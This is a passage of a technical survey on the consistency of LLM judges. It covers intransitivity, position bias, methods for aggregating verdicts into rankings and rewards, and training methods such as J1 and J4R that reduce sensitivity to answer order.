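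### Estimating reliability with a jury

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, used consistency to decide how much weight each judge on a panel should get. Their jury had eight small open-weight models, which compared news summaries from a dataset called SummEval and chatbot replies from another called Topical-Chat. The team extended the Bradley-Terry model so that each judge k has its own noise level tₖ:

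Pₖ(x beats y) = σ((s(x) − s(y)) / tₖ)

All the judges share the scores s. A large noise level tₖ pulls judge k's probabilities towards one half, so 1/tₖ estimates that judge's reliability. The fit finds the scores and noise levels together, without human labels.

These reliability estimates correlated strongly with the share of triples that were not circular, at 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. This mainly shows that two measures of consistency agree, since both are computed from the same comparisons. No set of scores fits circular preferences well, so the model assigns a high noise level to a judge that has them.

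The comparison with human ratings is more informative, since those ratings played no part in the fit. The estimates correlated with how well each judge's own rankings matched human scores, at 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat. But with only eight judges, both correlations are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.95 for SummEval and includes zero for Topical-Chat.

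Model strength may again be part of the explanation. Llama 3.2 3B's rankings of summaries were almost unrelated to human scores on two of the four criteria, and one very weak judge among eight can produce much of a correlation. But size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Qwen2.5 3B's rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with human scores, compared with 0.26 for a DeepSeek model with more than twice as many parameters.

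On SummEval, giving each judge its own noise level modestly raised the jury's correlation with human scores, from 0.494 to 0.505. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently prefer longer responses, the method can't distinguish this biased majority from a correct minority. The shared scores will then reflect the bias, and a judge without it may look unreliable.

Shared errors are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was even stronger among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes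 the judges share.

### Prompts that raise both accuracy and cycles

Comparing one judge across different prompts removes differences in model strength. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 with the four prompts whose cycle rates appeared earlier.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Four-answer sets with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for clear winners (P2) | 85.7% | 6.7% |
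| Asks for clear winners (P5) | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| Asks for clear winners (P3) | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| Asks for a tie when in doubt (P4) | 76.8% | 2.3% |

The more accurate the prompt, the more cycles it produced, and the correlation between accuracy and cycle rate across these four prompts is 0.98. A tester who chose the prompt with the fewest cycles would have picked the least accurate one. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe accuracy and stability as separate dimensions of quality.

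They attribute the pattern to ties, which reduce both correct verdicts and opportunities for cycles. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how it scored ties. According to a caption, accuracy excludes them, but the algorithm in the appendix counts them as misses. The second account fits the results better. If ties were excluded, a judge that declines to decide the hardest pairs should be more accurate on the rest, but the cautious prompt scored lowest.

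By a rough calculation, random ties could explain the cautious prompt's lower accuracy and part of its lower cycle rate. If it had replaced a random tenth of the best prompt's verdicts with ties, accuracy would have fallen from 85.7 percent to about 77 percent, which matches the observed drop. About 73 percent of the circular triples would have survived, giving a cycle rate of around 5 percent, but the observed rate was 2.3 percent. The cautious prompt probably produced most of its ties on close pairs, where cycles are most common, and this could account for the remaining difference. A fairer comparison of prompts would count cycles only among triples without ties and report accuracy separately for the pairs that every prompt decided.

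### Reasoning before the verdict

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, can also move accuracy and transitivity in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues tested it on MT-Bench, averaging each judge's probabilities over both orders of the two responses.

| Judge | Reasoning first? | Accuracy | Intransitive triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 85.9% | 0.3% |
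| GPT-4o | Yes | 87.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 76.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 80.0% | 4.0% |

GPT-4o was both more accurate and more transitive than Llama, in line with the results from SAGE. But within each judge, reasoning raised accuracy and made intransitivity more common. Consistency can thus help to separate a strong judge from a weak one and still mislead a developer who is tuning either of them. (Reasoning doesn't always help accuracy. On RewardBench, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 90.5 to 88.6 percent.)

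Xu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between flips and cycles, though they didn't measure accuracy in this test. When GPT-4-Turbo judged their closest trio of models, it preferred the same answers in both orders on 217 of 805 instructions without reasoning and 301 with it. But transitivity violations rose from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the tie band.

This is probably because reasoning makes a judge more decisive. In Wang and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict distribution on MT-Bench averaged 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. When a judge is almost certain that x is better in one order and that y is better in the other, its probabilities average to nearly one half, which makes violations more likely, as with GPT-3.5-Turbo earlier. Without reasoning, the same judge's probabilities might average 0.65, which still shows a preference.

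Xu and colleagues' counts fit this explanation. Among instructions where order changed at least one preference, the share with violations rose from 11 percent without reasoning to 30 percent with it. Among those where order made no difference, there was one violation with reasoning and one without. Reasoning therefore left GPT-4-Turbo's stable preferences as transitive as before, and the extra violations came from how the test combined contradictory verdicts.

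Decisiveness also explains an apparent disagreement about position bias. Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces it, while Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes severe cases more common. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, reasoning reduced the average gap between the two orders from 0.132 to 0.108, but raised the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight, from 0.056 to 0.100. Order affected the judge less overall, but when it mattered, it tended to reverse the verdict completely. Feng and colleagues found that more reasoning slightly improved both SAGE scores for gpt-oss-120b, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' result on flips.

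### What SAGE's human baseline measures

Tests of accuracy usually rely on human labels, which can also be inconsistent. SAGE's annotators gave conflicting verdicts on 33 percent of hard pairs, but different people judged the two orders of each pair, so this figure mixes self-contradiction with disagreement between people.

Suppose half of the annotators always prefer x and the other half always prefer y. Each annotator is perfectly consistent, but two chosen at random will disagree half the time. The same can happen on a smaller scale in SAGE, so its 33 percent could include a lot of self-contradiction or none. That figure is close to the 34 and 37 percent disagreement between annotators in the two datasets mentioned earlier. A fair comparison of people with models would require showing both orders to the same person, far enough apart that the person forgets the first verdict, or giving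 the two orders to two different models.

The limit of 1 − f/2 on accuracy also applies when the two verdicts come from different people, because if one answer is really better, two people who disagree can't both be right. With 33 percent disagreement, the annotators' average accuracy on hard pairs was at most 83 percent. If they made independent errors at equal rates and declared no ties, it was about 79 percent, and even a perfect judge would agree with a single annotator only about 79 percent of the time. This supports Feng and colleagues' warning against treating human labels as a gold standard, but only for questions that have a right answer. When the better answer depends on the reader's taste, two people can disagree without either being wrong.

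## Turning inconsistent verdicts into rankings and rewards

Users of a judge usually want its verdicts combined into one winner per pair, a leaderboard of models, or a reward for every answer in a training batch. If the verdicts conflict, producing any of these requires discarding some information.

### Combining the two orders

Suppose a judge picks x with probability 0.9 when x comes first and 0.4 when x comes second. There are three common ways to turn these two probabilities into one result.

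| Method | Result | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | x, with probability 0.65 | How much the order mattered |
| Call a disagreement a tie | Tie | Which answer the judge favoured overall, and by how much |
| Ask once, in a random order | x 90% or 40% of the time, depending on the order | Any sign of position bias on this pair |

Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judge calls as judging it in both orders. This can be good enough for a leaderboard, because an even mix of orders over hundreds of questions cancels most of the bias in a model's win rate. A reward depends on only a few comparisons, so the bias remains.

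Averaging over the two orders keeps the right winner if position adds a constant to the log-odds, but it shrinks the margin. In this example, the log-odds imply that an unbiased judge would pick x 71 percent of the time rather than 65 percent. The shrinkage is severe for heavily biased judges. If the quality gap is 1 and the position effect is 4 on the log-odds scale, an unbiased judge would pick x 73 percent of the time, but the average is 52 percent.

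This helps to explain why Xu and colleagues found that averaging, compared with random ordering, reduced transitivity violations for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly raised them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge. On more than 96 percent of instructions, order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences. Averaging removed this bias but left the judge with little preference, so many of its verdicts became ties.

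### TrustJudge keeps the probabilities

Wang and colleagues try to improve on the usual tie rule with TrustJudge. Their main method adds the probabilities that the judge gives each outcome (x, y or a tie) across the two orders, then picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the probabilities for x, y and a tie are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in one order, and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 in the other. The most likely verdict is x in the first order and y in the second, so the usual rule records a tie. TrustJudge's totals are 1.30, 0.55 and 0.15, so x wins.

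| Judge | Sets of four with a violation: tie rule | TrustJudge | Exact matches with correct verdict: tie rule | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

Both measures favour a method that declares fewer ties. Contradictory ties count as violations, so even a judge that answers at random would lower its violation rate from 94 to 62.5 percent if it stopped declaring ties. When one answer is better, exact match counts every tie as wrong, whereas guessing would get half of those pairs right. The RewardBench test by Wang, Zhang and Choi described earlier is better evidence that the probabilities contain useful information, because it gave ties half a point and combining probabilities still raised accuracy a lot.

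TrustJudge also has a variant for cases where the outcome probabilities are hard to extract. It measures the judge's perplexity (how unpredictable the model finds a text) for each order and keeps the verdict from the order with lower perplexity. This discards the other verdict, and it is not obvious why the more predictable order should give the better verdict. The variant left violations in 6.6 percent of sets for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.5 percent for GPT-4o, more than the main method but far fewer than the tie rule.

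For judges that score one answer at a time, TrustJudge replaces the most likely score with the expected score. In one example from the paper, the judge gives a 3 with probability 0.62 and a 4 with probability 0.38, so the score becomes 3.38 instead of 3. TrustJudge also has the judge score out of 100, then rescales the result to five points. (The paper's formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves, which would pull every score towards the middle of the scale. Ordinary normalisation fits the paper's description better.) For Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts between scores and pairwise verdicts fell from 23.3 to 14.9 percent. With G-Eval, an earlier method that also weights scores by their probabilities, the rate was already down to 15.8 percent.

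Finer scores also gave somewhat better training data. Wang and colleagues used them to choose preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. Using finer scores instead of ordinary five-point scores raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 20.9 to 24.2 percent for a Llama model and from 15.1 to 18.8 percent for a Qwen model. After a correction for answer length, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 1.7 points, so more than half of the raw improvement may reflect longer answers.

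### Leaderboards that depend on the baseline

The widely used benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard save money by comparing every model with a single baseline model. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the choice of baseline determines which model ranks first. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on 60 percent of questions. Against baseline A, C scores 60 percent and B scores 40 percent, so C leads. A leads if the baseline is B, and B leads if it is C.

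Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models using each one in turn as the baseline. Only four models had the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61 percent of models kept their rank from one list to another.

Yet the same win rates contained no cycles. Rankings can depend on the baseline even without a cycle, because a stable leaderboard needs strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose x beats y. Ranking them by win rate against a baseline z preserves that order if x's win rate against z is at least as high as y's. If y also beats z, strong stochastic transitivity requires exactly this. If z beats both, it requires z to beat y at least as often as z beats x, which is the same condition. If x beats z and z beats y, the condition holds automatically. So, leaving exact ties aside, every baseline gives the same order if and only if strong stochastic transitivity holds.

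In an example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 percent of the time and GPT-4o beat it only 68 percent. The two therefore tie if either is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo leads by four percentage points if the baseline is Claude 3 Opus.

The 20 percent figure probably overstates the problem. With 805 instructions, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 20 models' AlpacaEval win rates are only 2.7 points apart on average, so chance alone would reorder some neighbours. Exact rank is also a strict measure, because one model dropping from fifth to tenth changes the ranks of five others.

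A poor baseline can distort a leaderboard even when the judge is perfectly transitive. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as baselines on Arena-Hard, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and compared the resulting rankings with one from a full round robin. The best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model. Its Kendall correlation with the round robin was 0.957, so 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, at 0.818, or 21 pairs.

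As a baseline, o3 was too strong. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, and a question on which every other model loses gives no information about which of them is better. On average, two models got different results against o3 on only 45 percent of questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a tester needs 617 informative questions to reliably detect a model that wins 55 percent of them, which means 1,372 questions in total with o3 as the baseline. Very weak models had the same drawback, since nearly every other model beats them, so the researchers recommend a mid-ranking baseline.

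### Round robins and Swiss-style tournaments

To avoid relying on one baseline, Xu and colleagues compare every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores β to the results. The fit maximises

Σ W(i,j) ln σ(βᵢ − βⱼ)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of models, and W(i,j) adds up the judge's probabilities, averaged over both orders, that model i beats model j on each instruction. Using probabilities instead of counting whole wins improved agreement with human rankings slightly.

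The ranking is more robust mainly because every model is compared with all the others. The Bradley-Terry model adds little here. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so if all pairs have the same number of comparisons, the scores rank the models by average win rate.

The team checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The last column shows how many of the 190 model pairs the judge and the human voters rank differently, calculated from the Kendall correlation.

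| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The round robin fixes four or five pairs, though with only 20 models that could be partly luck. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers fixes 17 or 18. That preference can be transitive, so a method that only removes cycles would not correct it. Some of the round robin's gain may also have nothing to do with intransitivity, because AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, was near the top of this group, where Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that baselines are least informative.

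A round robin of 20 models takes 190 pairings instead of 19, and every new model has to play all the existing ones. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper tournament called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM, which borrows from chess tournaments and binary search:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen model that is already ranked.
2. Refit the Bradley-Terry scores.
3. Compare the new model with the one whose score is now closest to its own, skipping past opponents.
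4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until it has played about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

By this rule, ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 1,000 would take 10 pairings instead of 1,000. In repeated trials with random subsets of the 20 models, SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round robin did, and better than the fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues didn't test SWIM with length control, so the 96.4 and 86.3 percent figures apply only to the full round robin.

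SWIM needs the Bradley-Terry model because models face different opponents, so their raw win rates aren't comparable. But the scores rely on transitivity, which the judge may lack. If the judge's preferences are circular, a model's score will depend on which opponents it met.

### HodgeRank on three answers

Leaderboards average over hundreds of questions, but a reward has to come from the verdicts on a single question, where cycles are much harder to avoid. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced HodgeRank, which splits such verdicts into a part that fits a ranking and a part that consists of cycles.

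Let Y(x,y) be the margin by which the judge prefers x to y, so that swapping the answers changes its sign. HodgeRank looks for scores s that make

Σ (s(x) − s(y) − Y(x,y))²

as small as possible, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. If the judge has compared every pair, each answer's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of answers.

Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 0.5 for A over C. The scores are then (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5 for A, (−1 + 1)/3 = 0 for B, and (−1 − 0.5)/3 = −0.5 for C.

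| Comparison | Margin | Ranking part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The minus sign means the circular part favours C over A, so it runs from A to B to C and back to A with a strength of 0.5 per comparison. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the margins (1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25), so a third of the total is circular. Jiang and colleagues use this remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They stress that a large remainder needn't be noise, since the preferences may really be circular.

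A beats C in this example, so the verdicts do not form a cycle, but they still have a circular part because the margins don't add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A should beat C by 2. A tester who records only wins and losses counts every win as 1, and should therefore expect some circular part even from a perfect ranking. Under this scoring, a transitive judge's circular share is 11 percent with three answers and 22 percent with six, and it approaches a third as the number of answers grows. A full cycle of three answers has a circular share of 100 percent.

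If some comparisons are missing, HodgeRank can also separate three-way cycles from longer cycles that contain no three-way cycles. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with foods. People's collective preferences might be circular among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly everyone prefers the second set to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the two sets but not within them.

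### Topological Consensus Rewards

HodgeRank measures the circular part of the verdicts but doesn't change them. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu et al.) instead deletes the verdicts that seem to cause the cycles, on the theory that these are mostly random errors. Its method, Topological Consensus Rewards, produces rewards for group-based reinforcement learning such as GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against the average of its group. The method has four steps.

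1. **Build the graph.** The judge compares every pair of answers, and each win becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser. Ties produce no arrow.
2. **Order the answers.** Move any answer without losses to the front and any answer without wins to the back. If there are none, move the answer with the most net wins (wins minus losses) to the front. Repeat with the remaining answers, counting only the arrows between them.
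3. **Drop the backward arrows.** Delete every arrow that runs from a later answer to an earlier one, which removes all cycles.
4. **Compute the rewards.** Each answer's reward is its net wins among the remaining arrows. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

Finding the fewest arrows to delete is computationally hard in general, so step 2 uses a fast approximation that takes under a millisecond for groups of up to eight answers. If the graph has no cycle, the method deletes nothing and each answer's reward is its net wins.

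The method can't order the items in a symmetrical cycle without a tie-break. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. D has no wins, so it ranks last. A, B and C each have one win and one loss against each other, so the ordering rule has no basis for choosing which goes first. If a tie-break puts A first, the order becomes A, B, C, D and the method drops C's win over A.

| Answer | Win rate | Net wins | Net wins after deletion |
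|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Win rate treats A, B and C as equal, which is all the verdicts support. Deletion rewards A over C, although the judge preferred C to A. A tie-break that started with B would have ranked them B, C, A. If the tie-break is random, these differences average out over many groups, but they add noise to the training signal within each group.

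Such ties are common in small groups. Without tied verdicts, four answers can form a cycle in three ways: three answers in a circle that all beat the fourth, three in a circle that all lose to it, or a pattern in which two answers have two wins each and the other two have one each. The first two patterns are symmetrical. In the third, the ordering rule has to choose between the two leaders, and if it picks the wrong one, it deletes two arrows when deleting one would be enough.

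### Does deletion improve training?

To test the method, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 real user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and repeated each training run five times. They measured the results on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The untrained model scored 49.1.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Delete a random arrow from each cycle | 51.6 | 0.9 |
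| Reverse a random arrow in each cycle | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Plackett-Luce (equivalent to Bradley-Terry for pairs) | 51.5 | 1.5 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 | 1.1 |

The method's advantage over win rate is 1.3 points, about twice its standard error. The advantage is probably real, since the method also beat win rate with all four judge prompts the team tried, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The gap was clearer on the first turn of MT-Bench, where the method scored 8.06 out of 10 and win rate scored 7.58, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

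Whether deleting arrows is what helps is much less clear. HodgeRank's scores are net wins divided by the number of answers, and GRPO's normalisation removes that constant. HodgeRank is therefore the natural control, because it gives exactly the rewards that Liu and colleagues' method would give without deletion. The two methods differ by 0.4 points, well within the noise. HodgeRank should also match win rate exactly if a tie counts as half a win, yet they differ by 0.9 points. That gap must come from a different treatment of ties or from chance, and either could also account for much of the 1.3 points. The MT-Bench comparison doesn't settle the question because it didn't include HodgeRank.

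Deletion was unlikely to have a large effect, because the judge, with the prompt used for these runs, produced a cycle in only 6.7 percent of four-answer sets on RewardBench 2, and the other sets had nothing to delete. Cycles may be more common in training, where all the answers come from one model and are closer in quality.

### When repair doesn't help

Gupta and Kumar tested whether repairing inconsistent verdicts brings rankings closer to human judgment, and found no benefit. They used four judges to rank eight summarisation systems by coherence, and compared each ranking with one based on human scores. Their repair method finds the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts, which Liu and colleagues' method only approximates.

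| Judge | Kendall correlation with humans: win rate | Exact repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

Eight systems form 28 pairs, so reversing one pair changes the correlation by 0.071. Repair thus corrected the order of one pair for Llama, put one in the wrong order for GPT-4o-mini, and made no net difference for the other two judges. Bradley-Terry scores gave the same correlations as win rate for all four judges, as expected in a complete round robin.

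Gupta and Kumar explain that the violations were too sparse for repair to change much. They also conclude that the violations are noise rather than systematic bias, but a null result on eight systems can't establish that. The result also doesn't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, who repair verdicts on each question separately. Gupta and Kumar compare overall rankings of systems, where most cycles on individual documents have already averaged out.

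Repair can only make verdicts agree with each other, so it cannot correct a judge that consistently prefers the wrong summaries. Mistral's ranking disagreed with the human one on 13 of the 28 pairs, barely better than chance, and repair left the agreement unchanged.

Cycles may be common enough elsewhere for the choice of method to matter more. *Close and Sort* (2026) reports that 35 percent of 3,600 sets of aggregated judge preferences contained a cycle of three. On those sets, its ordering method, which explicitly models the circular part of the preferences, fell short of the best possible fit by an average of 0.055 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.099 for the Borda count, which ranks by total wins. But the comparison measures fit to the judge's own preferences, so a closer fit doesn't show that the ranking is more accurate.

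## Training judges to ignore answer order

Correcting a judge's verdicts afterward takes extra work on every new set of comparisons. Training can instead make the judge less sensitive to answer order. Most methods start from pairs whose better answer is known and differ mainly in how closely they link the two orders of each pair.

### Balancing and duplicating the training pairs

The simplest precaution is to put the better answer first in half of the training examples and second in the other half. Otherwise the judge can earn rewards by learning which position tends to win. The same imbalance can distort a test. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the judge RRM-7B on pairs of answers to prompts with precise instructions. The judge scored 75.8 percent in one order and 29.6 percent when every pair was swapped.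 It evidently favoured one position, which held most of the better answers in the first order. Its average over the two orders was 52.7 percent, little better than guessing.

The judge trained in that paper saw the answers in random order, and its accuracy was stable when the order changed. But a judge can be equally accurate in both orders and still change its verdicts when the answers are swapped, because biases in opposite directions can cancel. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.7 percent in one order and 54.1 percent in the other, yet it changed its verdict on 44 percent of the pairs.

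Balancing removes the reward for favouring a position, but the judge still sees each pair only once. Duplication includes both orders of every pair as separate examples, which doubles the training set. This still doesn't directly reward consistency. Suppose the judge can't tell which of two answers is better. If it always picks the one shown first, it gets exactly one of the two examples right. If it picks the same answer in both orders, it is equally likely to get both right or both wrong, so its average reward is the same.

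### J1 rewards the judge only if both orders are right

For *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges with GRPO on 22,000 synthetic pairs. About 17,000 came from real user prompts, and a model produced the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the prompt. The other 5,000 were mathematics problems, where the worse answer had the wrong result. Both orders of a pair went into the same training batch, so the reward could depend on both:

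reward = 1 if the judge is right in both orders, and 0 otherwise

This joint rule gives the judge more reward for improving in its weaker order. Let a be its chance of being right in one order and b its chance in the other. Separate rewards give a + b on average, so an improvement adds the same amount in either order. The joint rule gives ab on average. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, an extra percentage point in the weaker order adds 4.5 times as much reward as one in the stronger order. A judge that always picks the first answer gets no reward. The drawback is that the rule gives little guidance on pairs that the judge usually gets wrong in both orders, because a and b are both small.

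The team used PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs in which one answer is verifiably right, to compare this rule with simpler training. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column can be calculated from the first three, because adding the two accuracies double-counts the pairs the judge got right in both orders.

| Training | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped | Right in both | Flipped | Right in neither |
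|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 21.4% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 22.4% |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, joint reward | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.3% |

(The last three columns don't always add up to 100, probably because some outputs contained no readable verdict.)

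Duplication did not reduce flips here. The joint reward did, and it raised consistent accuracy (the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders) by 4.8 points. But accuracy in each order fell slightly, and the share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders rose by 5.8 points.

The joint reward can lead to this result, even though it gives nothing for a wrong verdict, because it rewards consistent guessing. If length is unrelated to quality, a judge that always picks the longer answer is right half the time, and so is one that always picks the first answer. The joint reward averages 0.5 for the judge that picks by length and zero for the judge that picks by position. A judge can therefore raise its reward by replacing a positional habit with any rule that depends only on the answers' content. On new pairs, that rule will produce consistent errors as well as consistent successes.

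Results were somewhat better on JudgeBench, a much smaller set of 350 difficult pairs, where the joint reward raised consistent accuracy from 42.0 to 45.4 percent and average accuracy from 57.3 to 58.5 percent. The judge still strongly favored one position. With separate rewards, the judge got 21 percent of pairs right only in the original order and 9 percent only after the swap. With the joint reward, the figures were 7 and 19 percent, so the imbalance reversed but stayed about the same size. The J1 models in the paper's main results use both orders with separate rewards, not the joint reward.

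Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores one answer at a time, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. This judge's verdict can't change with answer order, but it can give both answers the same score. At 8 billion parameters, it was right on 53.8 percent of PPE Correctness pairs and tied on 9.4 percent. The team concludes that it outperforms the pairwise judge, whose consistent accuracy was at most 43.9 percent. But if a tie counts as half right, the scoring judge's accuracy was 58.5 percent, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average over both orders. At 70 billion parameters, the scoring judge had higher consistent accuracy than the pairwise judge (65.0 versus 61.2 percent) but slightly lower average accuracy (71.9 versus 72.6 percent).

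### J4R compares outputs across both orders

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) links the two answer orders within GRPO. The Salesforce team first compared 11 judges on four benchmarks and found that consistency (the share of pairs whose verdict doesn't flip when the order is swapped) fell as tasks got harder. It was very low on JudgeBench, the only one of the four focused on reasoning. They interpret this as judges guessing, but flips can also come from a fixed positional bias or, as Brocai and Becker argue, from pairs that are too close to call.

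J4R is a 7-billion-parameter judge for reasoning tasks. The team started from an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, and trained it on about 10,000 pairs of answers. They had three language models answer mathematics and reading comprehension questions 20 times each, then paired right answers with wrong ones. The judge earns 1 point for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, plus half a point for correct formatting or minus half a point for incorrect formatting.

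The training method is called Equivalent Initial State GRPO, or EIS-GRPO. In ordinary GRPO, all the outputs in a group come from the same prompt, and an output's score relative to its group is called its advantage. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. EIS-GRPO samples 16 outputs for each order of a pair and adds two advantages together:

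advantage = (R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of the 16 in the same order) / (standard deviation of those 16)

R is the output's reward. The joint term compares an output with outputs from both answer orders, and the per-order term compares it only with outputs for the same prompt.

Suppose all 32 outputs have the right format, and the judge is right in 12 of 16 outputs in its strong order but 4 of 16 in its weak order. The mean reward is 1.0 overall, 1.25 in the strong order, and 0.75 in the weak order. The standard deviation is 0.5 overall and 0.43 within each order.

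| Output | Number | Reward | Joint term | Per-order term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong order, right | 12 | 1.5 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Strong order, wrong | 4 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Weak order, right | 4 | 1.5 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Weak order, wrong | 12 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The largest positive advantage goes to right verdicts in the weak order, where the judge most needs encouragement.

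The joint term matters most when the judge always picks the same position. All 16 outputs are then right in one order and wrong in the other. The rewards within each order are identical, so the per-order term is zero and ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the pair. The joint term still gives +1 to every right output and −1 to every wrong one.

### Why the joint term failed alone

Xu and colleagues also tried training with the joint term alone. Consistent accuracy on JudgeBench stayed at 49.14 percent, and consistency rose only slightly, from 68.86 to 69.43 percent.

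Their explanation is that right verdicts in the weak order get too little credit, because the joint term compares them with the many right verdicts in the strong order. In the example above, they get +1.00, the same as right verdicts in the strong order, although they are three times as rare. The per-order term gives them +1.73. (The paper's own example makes the gap look larger, but it uses rewards that the scoring rule can't produce. It also misprints the joint term for these outputs as 1.732, where its other figures imply 0.285.)

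Noise may also have contributed. In ordinary GRPO, the advantages for each prompt add up to zero. With the joint term alone, they add up to +8 in the strong order and −8 in the weak one. Training then tends to reinforce whatever the judge wrote in the strong order and suppress what it wrote in the weak order, including wording unrelated to the verdict. These effects should average out over many samples, but they make each update less precise. Neither problem should have stopped training from achieving anything, so something else may have gone wrong in this run.

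### Where J4R's gain comes from

With both terms, consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 49.14 to 56.86 percent and consistency from 68.86 to 81.14 percent. These figures determine the other outcomes if there were no ties (the prompt didn't offer them) or unreadable verdicts. Consistency minus consistent accuracy is the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders. For the remaining pairs, the verdict changed with the order, so it was right in one order and wrong in the other.

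The table also includes the team's three baselines, trained with ordinary GRPO. One balanced the positions, and two duplicated the pairs, one with 16 outputs per prompt and the other with 32. The version with 32 took twice as long to train.

| Training | Right in both | Wrong in both | Flipped | Average accuracy | Stable verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% | 64.7% | 71.4% |
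| Balanced | 52.0% | 21.4% | 26.6% | 65.3% | 70.8% |
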